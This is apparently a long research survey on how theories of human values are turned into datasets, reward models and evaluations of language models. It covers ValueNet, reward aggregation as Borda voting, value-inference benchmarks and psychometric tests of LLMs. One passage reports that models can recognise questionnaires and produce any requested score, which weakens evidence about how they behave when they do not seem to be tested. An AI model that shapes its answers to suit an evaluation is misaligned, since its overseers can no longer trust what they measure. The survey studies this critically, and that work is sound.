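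Theories that treat values as stable and theories that treat them as constructed conflict less than they seem to. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) cites a study that followed 270 young adults for eight years and found that their basic values were substantially stable. The prices people put on gambles vary much more from one session to the next. These findings can both be true if people have a lasting ranking of broad goals but have to work out what a particular promise is worth when someone asks. The theories would conflict only if one of them claimed that a stable ranking determines the price.

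Groups can also hold values, and a group may decide what a value means. Osman and d'Inverno give the example of a mutual-aid community in which fairness means not asking for more help than one volunteers. If the volunteers mostly support older people, who rarely volunteer themselves, fairness might instead mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Under the first meaning, whether Dana's friend was entitled to ask for help depends on how much the friend has helped others. Under the second, it matters more whether Dana has done her share. We can't tell which meaning applies from Ruth's fairness score alone.

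### Do the measures overlap?

If two questionnaires measured the same thing, a model would need only one of them. In 2021, Gilad Feldman compared basic values with moral foundations by combining five large samples from different cultures, with 32,492 people in total. People who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement tended to score higher on care and fairness, the *individualising* foundations. People who put conservation above openness to change tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity, the *binding* foundations. The correlations rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle, as his theory predicts.

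Feldman also found that each theory helped predict moral attitudes and behaviour beyond what the other predicted, which suggests that the two aren't interchangeable. But in a sample this large, even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant, so the finding alone doesn't show that a model should use both.

Some of the overlap could come from how people answer questions, because someone who tends to agree with everything would score high on both questionnaires. *Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined self-ratings with ratings by other people for 924 participants. Conservation still partly converged with the binding foundations, but self-transcendence didn't converge with the individualising foundations, even though that pair sounds most alike. A separate analysis of 555 pairs of twins found genetic links between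 values and foundations in both cases.

The overlap may also depend on where people live. *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* describes a meta-analysis in which the links between values and moral attitudes varied with people's social context.

Measures from economics overlap even less with basic values. Nezlek asked 1,655 American students to choose nine times how to allocate points to themselves and a stranger. In one example, they could take 500 and give the stranger 100, take 500 and give 500, or take 550 and give 300. About 70% mostly chose options like 500 each, 23% mostly maximised their own points, and 7% mostly tried to get as far ahead of the stranger as possible. Group membership explained 4.0% of the variation in how much students valued power, 3.7% for universalism and 1.9% for benevolence.

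The link with benevolence may be weak because Schwartz's questions are about people close to the respondent, while the game involved a stranger. Nezlek tested this by adding two questions about benevolence to people in general. The game explained 1.7% of the variation in those answers, so the difference between friends and strangers doesn't seem to be the main reason. Most of the values had only two questions each, which would also weaken the relationships. Still, a researcher could infer little about Dana's basic values from how she divides points with a stranger.

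### A combined map

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) links Schwartz's 19 narrower values to moral foundations and kinds of cooperation. The researchers used these links to write statements for a study comparing people with language models. The table arranges the links by moral concern and leaves out those to labels such as autonomy and the environment, which are not among the seven kinds of cooperation.

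| Theory | Concern | Linked values |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Care | Benevolence (both kinds), universalism (all three), security (both), interpersonal conformity, humility |
| | Fairness | Benevolence (both), universalism (concern, tolerance), self-direction (both), achievement |
| | Liberty | Self-direction (both), universalism (concern, tolerance), stimulation, hedonism |
| | Authority | Power (both), security (both), achievement, face, tradition, conformity to rules |
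| | Loyalty | Face, tradition, interpersonal conformity |
| | Purity | Tradition, humility, universalism (nature) |
| Cooperation | Family | Benevolence (both), personal security |
| | Group loyalty | Societal security, tradition, face |
| | Reciprocity | Benevolence (both), achievement, self-direction of thought, interpersonal conformity, humility |
| | Bravery | None |
| | Respect | Power (dominance) |
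| | Fairness | Universalism (concern, tolerance) |
| | Property | Power (resources) |

Zheng and colleagues based these links on their own reading of the theories, not on correlations between people's answers. Some of the links are doubtful. For example, the map links power to the authority foundation, although power is about wanting control over others and the foundation is about deferring to authority. The map also links achievement to fairness, although Feldman found that people who favour self-enhancement, which includes achievement, tend to score lower on the individualising foundations, which include fairness.

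The team then asked 35 people, recruited through personal networks, to sort 140 statements into nine columns, from +4 for the most important principles to −4 for the most unacceptable. Each column held a fixed number of statements, so people couldn't rate everything highly. Zheng and colleagues found three shared viewpoints. The statement closest to Dana's case, "Breaking a promise for personal advantage is a serious moral failure", scored +2, −2 and 0 in the three viewpoints. A statement that people may sometimes put their career before community service scored +3, −2 and +1.

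These scores may not measure how much people care about promises. In the viewpoint shared by 22 of the 35 people, the promise statement scored +2, the statement that betraying a close friend's trust for personal gain is deeply wrong scored −3, and the statement that very unequal pay for the same work is unjust scored −4. Some participants may have put the last two statements at the "unacceptable" end because they condemned betrayal and unequal pay, not because they disagreed with the statements.

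## How have these theories been built into datasets and models?

Before a machine can learn from a theory of value, researchers have to turn the theory into questions that people can answer about particular pieces of text. What the machine learns depends on those questions and on how the researchers handle differing answers.

### ValueNet

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made the fullest early attempt to build a theory of human values into a dataset. They created *VALUENET*, which covers Schwartz's ten values, to help chatbots take people's values into account. Their models are long out of date, but researchers still use their labels.

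Qiu and colleagues started from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday situations that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020. They drew up keywords for each value and picked out situations that contained them. Then 443 online workers who had passed a test read the definition of a value and judged whether each situation promoted it ("yes"), went against it ("no") or had nothing to do with it ("unrelated"). Four workers judged each situation. Agreement was 64.9%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters). The team kept only situations on which at least three of the four agreed. The final dataset has 21,374 situations, averaging about 12 words, labelled +1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 0 for "unrelated". Qiu and colleagues call these numbers "utility".

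They trained several language models on three quarters of the data and tested them on a tenth. BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, gave the right label 61% of the time. A much simpler method that relies mostly on which words appear was right 58% of the time. The published scores imply that about half of the test labels were −1, so always answering "no" would have been right about 50% of the time. BERT scored 60% on tradition but only 35% on power.

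A model called BART had the highest accuracy, 67%, but its reported score for recognising −1 labels was zero. These figures can't both be right, because a model that missed every −1 could be right at most half the time. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the table. Only BART chose between three categories instead of estimating a number. If the team numbered the categories 0, 1 and 2 but reported the scores under −1, 0 and +1, the zero is the score for a category that didn't exist. BART would then have found about 53% of the +1 labels, given its 67% accuracy, which is plausible.

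Adding the value scores to other systems helped slightly. For example, BERT's accuracy at identifying which of 32 emotions a person felt rose from 42.9% to 45.7%. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (2021), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues also used the scores to predict what characters in a text-adventure game would do. Their model scored the character's description and each possible action on the ten values, then compared the two sets of scores. This raised accuracy from 54.5% to 56.4%, while people reached 62%.

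### Why +1 isn't a utility

ValueNet's labels give only the direction in which a situation affects one value, so they don't rank a person's options as an economist's utility function does. If Dana cancels on her friend to work a shift, the labels might be −1 for benevolence and +1 for achievement, but the dataset doesn't show which value matters more to her. The labels also don't record the size of an effect, so forgetting to answer a friend's message and abandoning a friend in hospital could both get −1 for benevolence.

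The spacing of the labels has no justification either. Most of the models learned by minimising squared error, which treats the step from "no" to "unrelated" as equal to the step from "unrelated" to "yes". Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, equal steps would mean that someone is indifferent between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the other two, but nobody asked the workers to make that kind of comparison.

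In the game experiment, "utility" has yet another meaning, the distance between the character's ten scores and the action's, so a *smaller* utility is presumably better.

van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, asked less of the labels. They counted both +1 and −1 as "relevant" and tested whether models could identify which values a text involves. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed values and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. Qiu and colleagues' model scored 0.59 on ValueNet, and a BERT model that van der Meer and colleagues trained on the same data scored 0.66. On a separate set of written arguments, the new model scored 0.57, while looking up words in a dictionary of value terms scored 0.64. So much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to ValueNet.

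The team added the arguments to the training data, then used the model to estimate the values of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. In most of 100 tests, the evidence favoured the view that value profiles were as similar between users who disagreed as between users who agreed. How often someone mentions a value may be a poor measure of how much they care about it.

### Throwing away disagreement

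If the public were evenly split on whether a situation promotes benevolence, four workers chosen at random would split two against two in 6 cases out of 16, and ValueNet's filter would remove the situation. In the other 10, at least three would agree by chance, and the dataset would record a consensus that doesn't exist. In an "augmented" version, Qiu and colleagues kept situations with less agreement but labelled them "unrelated", so a situation that two workers called kind and two called unkind would get the same label as one that has nothing to do with kindness.

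*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the disagreement about which values a text expresses comes from consistent differences between people, which filtering would treat as carelessness. In the study, 1,079 people judged a total of 5,211 social media posts, marking which of Schwartz's 19 values each post expressed. Everyone who judged a post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for all people and not tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The team then built a model that adjusted its predictions to each person using a few of their answers. Its predictions correlated with that person's other answers 66% more strongly than other people's answers did, and 28% more strongly than the consensus did. If people had disagreed only through carelessness, a few answers from one person would not have helped predict the rest.

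These ratings describe what a post expresses, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether it is right. But Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that even the value labels a model uses to predict approval should sometimes depend on who is reading.

### Other questions to ask

ETHICS, a set of tests that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, includes a task for which people picked the more pleasant of two scenarios. A model then learned from these choices to give each scenario a number. This is closer to how economists estimate utilities, but the number measures pleasantness, which Kahneman called experienced utility. The number could be higher for cancelling on a friend than for carrying her boxes, even if cancelling is wrong.

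For Social Chemistry, workers wrote "rules of thumb" that express norms, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Several rules can apply to one situation. Liwei Jiang and colleagues first released Delphi in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2025. Delphi learned from many such judgments to respond to a description of a situation with a short verdict, such as "it's rude". It didn't need a list of values, but its verdicts don't show which consideration led to them.

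In Value Kaleidoscope, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues used a language model to list the values, rights and duties relevant to an action, and whether each supports or opposes it. For example, compassion supports stealing bread to save a starving child. The lists keep conflicting considerations but don't settle which should take priority.

The table applies each design to Dana's story, with invented outputs.

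| Project | Possible output | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | Benevolence −1, achievement +1 | How much each value matters |
| ETHICS, pleasantness task | Working the shift 1.2, carrying boxes 0.4 | Whether cancelling is wrong |
| Social Chemistry | "You shouldn't cancel on a friend at the last minute" | What to do when rules conflict |
| Delphi | "It's wrong" | The reason |
| Value Kaleidoscope | Duty to keep promises: against. Financial security: for | Which consideration wins |

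### Measuring and steering values by comparison

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tried to measure *how strongly* a text supports a value. When they asked several language models to rate the same texts from −10 to 10, the sign of the rating differed between models for 48% of texts. They then had the models compare texts, usually two at a time, and calculated scores using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. The sign of these scores differed between models for 29% of texts and matched ValueNet's label more often (86.8%, compared with 82.5% for ratings), though ValueNet's filter had removed many of the hard cases.

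The result is a database with about 10,000 scored texts for each value. To score a new reply, a language model ranks it against five texts from the database, then does this twice more with other texts. Kim and colleagues warn that the scores aren't comparable across values. A text that scores 8 for benevolence and 4 for power doesn't necessarily support benevolence more than power, so the scores can't be added up into a utility.

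The team then told ten models to answer as someone who endorsed or rejected a particular value, either slightly or strongly. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot in both directions, while Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved when told to reject benevolence. Conformity barely changed in either direction. When the instructions covered five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" mostly determined the result.

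Kim and colleagues also tested whether value profiles help predict survey answers. They used 5% of the data on 22 groups of Americans, such as members of a religion or supporters of a party, to build a profile of each group's values. They gave these profiles to three language models and asked for each group's most common answer to other questions. Compared with giving only the group's name, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The effect varied between groups, with Phi-4's accuracy rising from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but falling from 60.3% to 57.2% for regional ones.

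These gains don't show that using values improved the results, because the profiles came from the groups' own answers, while the comparison models were given no answers. A fairer test would have given those models the same 5% of answers without converting them into values.

### Learning weights from behaviour

Knowing which values an option serves isn't enough to predict a choice without weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into two parts. A model first learns how well each option serves each value, which they assume everyone agrees on. It then infers how much weight a particular person gives each value. In one of their examples, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability:

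| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She takes the motorway even though the city route is more efficient, because the motorway is so much better on sustainability.

For the first part, the model learns from pairs of action sequences, each labelled with a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much better one sequence serves a value than the other. Someone has to supply these numbers, but they show the size of the difference, which plain A-or-B choices don't, as Whitfill and Slocum pointed out. For the second part, the team used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. Their program tries a set of weights, predicts how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts them until the predicted actions match the observed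 ones.

In a simulated fire, the program recovered the weights for two values, professionalism and saving people at all costs, to within about 0.002. In a simulated road network based on Shanghai, it correctly predicted at least 95% of preferences between routes but sometimes got the weights wrong. For example, one simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

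It could make this mistake without mispredicting many choices because roads that save time in the simulation also tend to save fuel. The mistake would matter where saving fuel takes more time, because the estimated driver would accept one more unit of travel time to save a little over three units of fuel, while the real one wouldn't accept any delay to save fuel.

The results also come from favourable conditions. The simulated agents made choices by adding up weighted values, which was the assumption built into the program, and the program used their exact decision rules instead of a limited sample of choices. Real people may follow rules, refuse some trade-offs or disagree about what sustainability means.

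### One score for many raters

Reward models learn from people's comparisons of replies to give each reply a single score, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, so they don't need a list of values. A single score can represent what people want if they all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. When raters want different things, the score also determines whose preferences prevail.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to give each reply any score ranks replies by their *Borda score*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the reply to a randomly chosen alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the eighteenth century.

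Suppose Dana asks a chatbot what to do about the shift, and 100 raters compare three replies. Fifty-five raters like "keep your promise" best, then "work, but pay for a helper", then "cancel and apologise". The other 45 like paying for a helper best, then cancelling, then keeping the promise.

| Reply | Borda score | Reward | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your promise | 55% | 0.99 | 2 |
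| Work, but pay for a helper | 72.5% | 1.52 | 1 |
| Cancel and apologise | 22.5% | 0 | 0 |

Paying for a helper gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last, although a majority prefers keeping the promise to either alternative. The rewards also imply that 63% of raters prefer paying for a helper to keeping the promise, when only 45% do. Many developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair. The model then ranks replies by how many of these majority votes they win, so keeping the promise comes first and the views of the other 45 raters are lost.

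Neither result is obviously wrong. A compromise that everyone can accept may be better than the favourite of a narrow majority, but critics of Borda's method object that it favours bland options. Developers are choosing a voting rule even if they don't realise it.

Training the language model can magnify small differences in reward. In the standard method, the trained model's chance of giving a reply is proportional to its original chance multiplied by exp(β × reward). With β at 5, a reward lead of 0.53 multiplies the odds of recommending a helper over keeping the promise by 14. Near-duplicates also matter, as they did for Ruth's bowls of lentils. If the comparisons included nine wordings of "keep your promise", and raters had no overall favourite among them, then without anyone changing their mind, each wording would have a higher Borda score than paying for a helper.

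How much raters disagree depends on the task. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but that figure includes any difference on a five-point scale, and three people answering at random would disagree 96% of the time. Some ratings also differed by group, which is stronger evidence of real disagreement. For example, men rated the replies as less toxic than women did.

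When Ali and colleagues trained language models on every rating, toxicity fell about 53% more than when they trained on majority votes. This doesn't show that preserving disagreement caused the difference, because using every rating also gave the models more training examples, up to 5,475 compared with at most 1,761 (one per reply) under majority voting. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent its raters better.

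An alternative is to give each rater their own reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses everyone's data to learn a few scores for each reply, and learns separate weights for each rater. This resembles Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' weighted values, except that the scores come from patterns in the data and needn't correspond to a named value such as fairness. If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer, someone still has to choose a rule for combining the raters' preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly points out that methods designed for diverse raters can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

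### Values or surface features

Even when all the comparisons come from one person, they may not reveal what she values. Suppose someone always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that she wants explanations, or that she wants family doctors.

The Deep Value Benchmark, which Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, introduced, tests which of the two a language model picks up. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices, in which a value always goes together with a surface feature. It then predicts a choice in which the two come apart:

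| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (user always picks option 1) | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

In the test, a model will predict option 1 if it learned the value and option 2 if it learned the style. The benchmark uses five of Schwartz's values and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross. People had rated the surface features as shallow and about equally attractive either way.

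Nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and all nine did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and more examples didn't help. The rate was higher for some values, such as tradition (51%) and universalism (42%). Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

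Without that instruction, neither prediction is wrong, since the examples fit both explanations equally well. A user who always picks formal language may simply like formal language. The results with the instruction are more worrying, because it specified what to look for. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value from the choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test whether people do better. In their checks on the materials, participants who were told which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but they didn't have to infer that value themselves.

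The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, all released by April 2025, so the 30% may not hold for current ones. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters, so the benchmark doesn't directly test reward models. But reward models face the same ambiguity. If raters prefer honest replies and those replies are also longer, developers can't tell from the comparisons alone whether raters preferred them for their honesty or their length. To separate the two, developers would need to include short honest replies and long dishonest ones.

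## Can language models predict human judgments without a theory of value?

A developer could skip the value labels and weights and ask a large language model how people would judge a situation. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about how people behave and how others judge that behavior. If their answers are accurate enough, the developer can predict human judgments without a theory of value.

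### Guessing the average

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 short descriptions that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the descriptions from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each description received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked four language models to estimate the average ratings, without showing them any examples. They then compared each model's average absolute error with the distance between each person's own ratings and the averages. The last three columns of the table show how far each model overestimated (+) or underestimated (−) the average for three of the descriptions.

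| Model | Average error | People it beat | Reading in church | Mumbling at the movies | Kissing at the movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | −3.7 | −2.7 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | −1.5 | −3.0 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | +1.6 | −2.1 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | −4.1 | −2.8 | +2.2 |

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation between descriptions, and GPT-5's explained 91%. GPT-5 therefore ordered the descriptions slightly better, but it placed them less accurately on the scale.

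The comparison with individuals favors language models, because people were giving their own opinions, not trying to guess the average. Someone may know that most people disapprove of crying on a bus and still think it is fine. The averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 (0.32 × √40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, however well that person knows what others think. By the same arithmetic, the mean of about six people's ratings would be as close to the average as GPT-4.5's predictions were.

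Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they report what they think the shared norm is, not their personal taste. This is probably true to some extent, but a fair comparison would ask people to guess the average too, as the researchers acknowledge. Krupka and Weber did something close to this by paying people for matching the most common answer.

Because of the same spread, a model that predicted every average exactly would still miss a typical individual's rating by 1.6 points. An average of 4.5 could also mean either that everyone is lukewarm or that half the public approves and half objects.

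The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Chance variation in the human averages affects every model's error alike, but it would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. To explain some of these mistakes, Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated "reading in church" had hymns and scripture in mind, that mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film, and that fiction makes kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than it is. These explanations are guesses. Still, averaging several models won't remove an error that they share, and their agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right.

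### Judging whole stories

A phrase like "reading in church" leaves out who is involved and why. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 full posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Yudkin and colleagues studied. Each model chose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with the forum's official one, which comes from the comment with the most net votes.

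The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how consistently each model answered when it judged the same posts again. Alpha has the same scale as kappa.

| Judge | Only the other person at fault | Only the writer at fault | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76% | 17% | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 0.89 |
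| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 0.37 |

GPT-4 agreed with Reddit more than the other models did, though its alpha was only 0.34. It blamed writers about as often as Reddit did, but often blamed different ones. The models agreed with each other much less than most of them agreed with themselves.

In one post, the writer refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. The top Reddit comment condemned the refusal because the sister needed emergency contraception. Most of the models weighed supporting her against encouraging her independence, and overlooked how serious it could be for her to go without it.

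The models did better as a group. The more models labelled the writer at fault, the larger the share of Reddit commenters who blamed the writer. Counting these labels might therefore give a rough idea of how divided people are, which a single verdict can't.

These results don't contradict those of Strimling and colleagues. All seven models are older than the four in the norms study, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The task is also harder, because the top comment is one person's verdict rather than an average. Sachdeva and van Nuenen didn't measure how often an ordinary commenter agrees with the top comment, so it isn't clear how low an alpha of 0.34 is.

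### Questionnaires for models

Predicting people's judgments is different from having values, and researchers have asked whether theories of human value also describe language models themselves. If they do, a short questionnaire could show what sort of advice a model tends to give.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Rewording the questions changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. But listing the answer options in reverse order, which should make no difference, changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer to only 19% of the questions about sexism when the order was reversed.

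The team then compared the scores with what the models wrote when asked for reference letters for men and women, advice on where Black and white people should look for a home, and advice on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires were valid, models with higher sexism scores should have written more sexist letters. The correlations were negative or weakly positive for all three questionnaires. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but used many words like "warm" in women's letters.

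The small number of models weakens this conclusion. A correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. For the same reason, it gives little support to the team's more positive finding that sexism and racism scores were related (0.47). The conclusion is also weaker because people's moral scores predict behaviour poorly too, as van den Berg and colleagues found.

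*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Meyer and others that found a clearer difference between people and models. Many questionnaires contain reversed statements, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". Across 29 questionnaires, people's answers to ordinary and reversed statements had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82, while the answers of 56 language models had positive correlations of 0.61 to 0.81. Models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite, so their scores mostly measured a tendency to agree.

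Models may also have learned the questionnaires from their training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four questionnaires, one of them a 40-question version of Schwartz's. The models could nearly always identify which trait or value a question measured (an average F1 score of 0.94). When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 2.

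Neither result proves that the models had memorised anything. A person who had just read Schwartz's definitions could also tell that a question about caring for nature measures universalism. GPT-5 could fill in the missing key word in 79% of the questions, which is better evidence of memorisation, though people might guess some of these words too. When the models tried to reproduce whole questions from memory, their attempts were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait was. But the results do show that many models can tell what a questionnaire is testing and produce whatever score someone asks for. A score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when nobody appears to be testing it.

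### Models on Schwartz's map

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions, then placed models and people in one space with a dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values. Most of the leading models were closest to a group that makes up about 10% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models cluster tightly around an idealised set of values outside the range of human diversity.

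Part of their evidence is that most models were further from every country than the two most distant countries are from each other (0.484). This comparison is unfair because averaging over a country's population removes most of the differences between people. The average distance between people was 0.527, so a typical person could fail the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from the average person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.643, both closer than the centre of that 10% group (0.691). But other models were unusual, such as GPT-5 (0.974) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505).

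The researchers also found that about half of the 21 models they list in detail gave less varied answers than the people of any country. But one person who answered the same survey many times would also vary less than a whole country, so it is stronger evidence of uniformity that models from different companies ended up near each other.

### Telling a model what to value

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) used Schwartz's theory differently, to prompt seven open models, the largest of which were Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, for example, and defined power in one sentence. They did this for all ten of Schwartz's values, combined the answers into simulated populations, and mapped them with multidimensional scaling.

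The maps resembled the human circle, with similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.88 out of 1. The best match came from populations in which models with no value prompt gave 53% of the answers. These models represented people with no single dominant value. Multidimensional scaling is biased towards circles, as Steinmetz and colleagues warned, but a circle with the values in the wrong order would have scored poorly.

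Yehudai and colleagues also checked whether values went together with the same behaviours in simulated people as in real people. For each behaviour questionnaire, they correlated the models' value–behaviour links with the human ones. The correlation averaged 0.78 for a game about giving to charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.45 for which causes people support, and 0.39 for helping and sharing.

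These figures measure whether the simulation reproduces the pattern of links between values and behaviour, but not the size of those links. Suppose three behaviours have correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 with benevolence in people, but 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4 in the simulation. The simulation would get a perfect score even though its correlations are four times as large, which makes people seem more predictable than they are. This matters because real links between values and behaviour are usually weak. The models may also have reproduced what psychologists have written about each value, as Han and colleagues' results would suggest. The study does show that one sentence from a theory can shift a model's answers to many questions in roughly the way the theory predicts.

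### Utilities that depend on the question

Economists' theories lead to a different test, which is whether a model's choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the choices:

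P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. This is similar to the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others.

A utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better. In the largest model, fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% for random choices. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

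Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and found some of the values disturbing. They fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated exchange rates, meaning how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, a small error in utility can greatly change the number of lives. If a is 1, an error of 0.7 in b doubles or halves the exchange rate.

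Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the inequality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales, only one of which had a neutral option. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the scale without that option, but answered "no preference" in every comparison on the scale that included it.

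An indifferent person who has to choose can also look biased. If Ruth doesn't care which of two identical bowls she gets but always takes the one on the left, her choices will be consistent but won't show how much she likes the food. Indifference can't fully explain an exchange rate of ten to one, though. A model that valued all lives equally should choose five American lives over one Japanese life, because five is more than one. Khan and colleagues apparently varied the countries but not the numbers of lives, so their result doesn't rule out unequal values. GPT-4o may also have learned to answer "no preference" to direct questions about nationality. Offering the neutral option when the numbers are unequal would help to show whether it values the lives equally.

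Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

Comparisons between models may be steadier than the scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 224 scenarios that set religious values against secular ones, or obedience against personal freedom. Changing the topic, the language or the model's role moved some scores by over 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. However, the researchers always presented the two options in the same order. Where they could identify which option raised the score, it was the second one 91% of the time. A model that tends to pick the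 second option would therefore score high under every condition, whatever its values. The team reports that a pilot study found no substantial effect of option order, but did not record the details.

### Moral judgment inside the models

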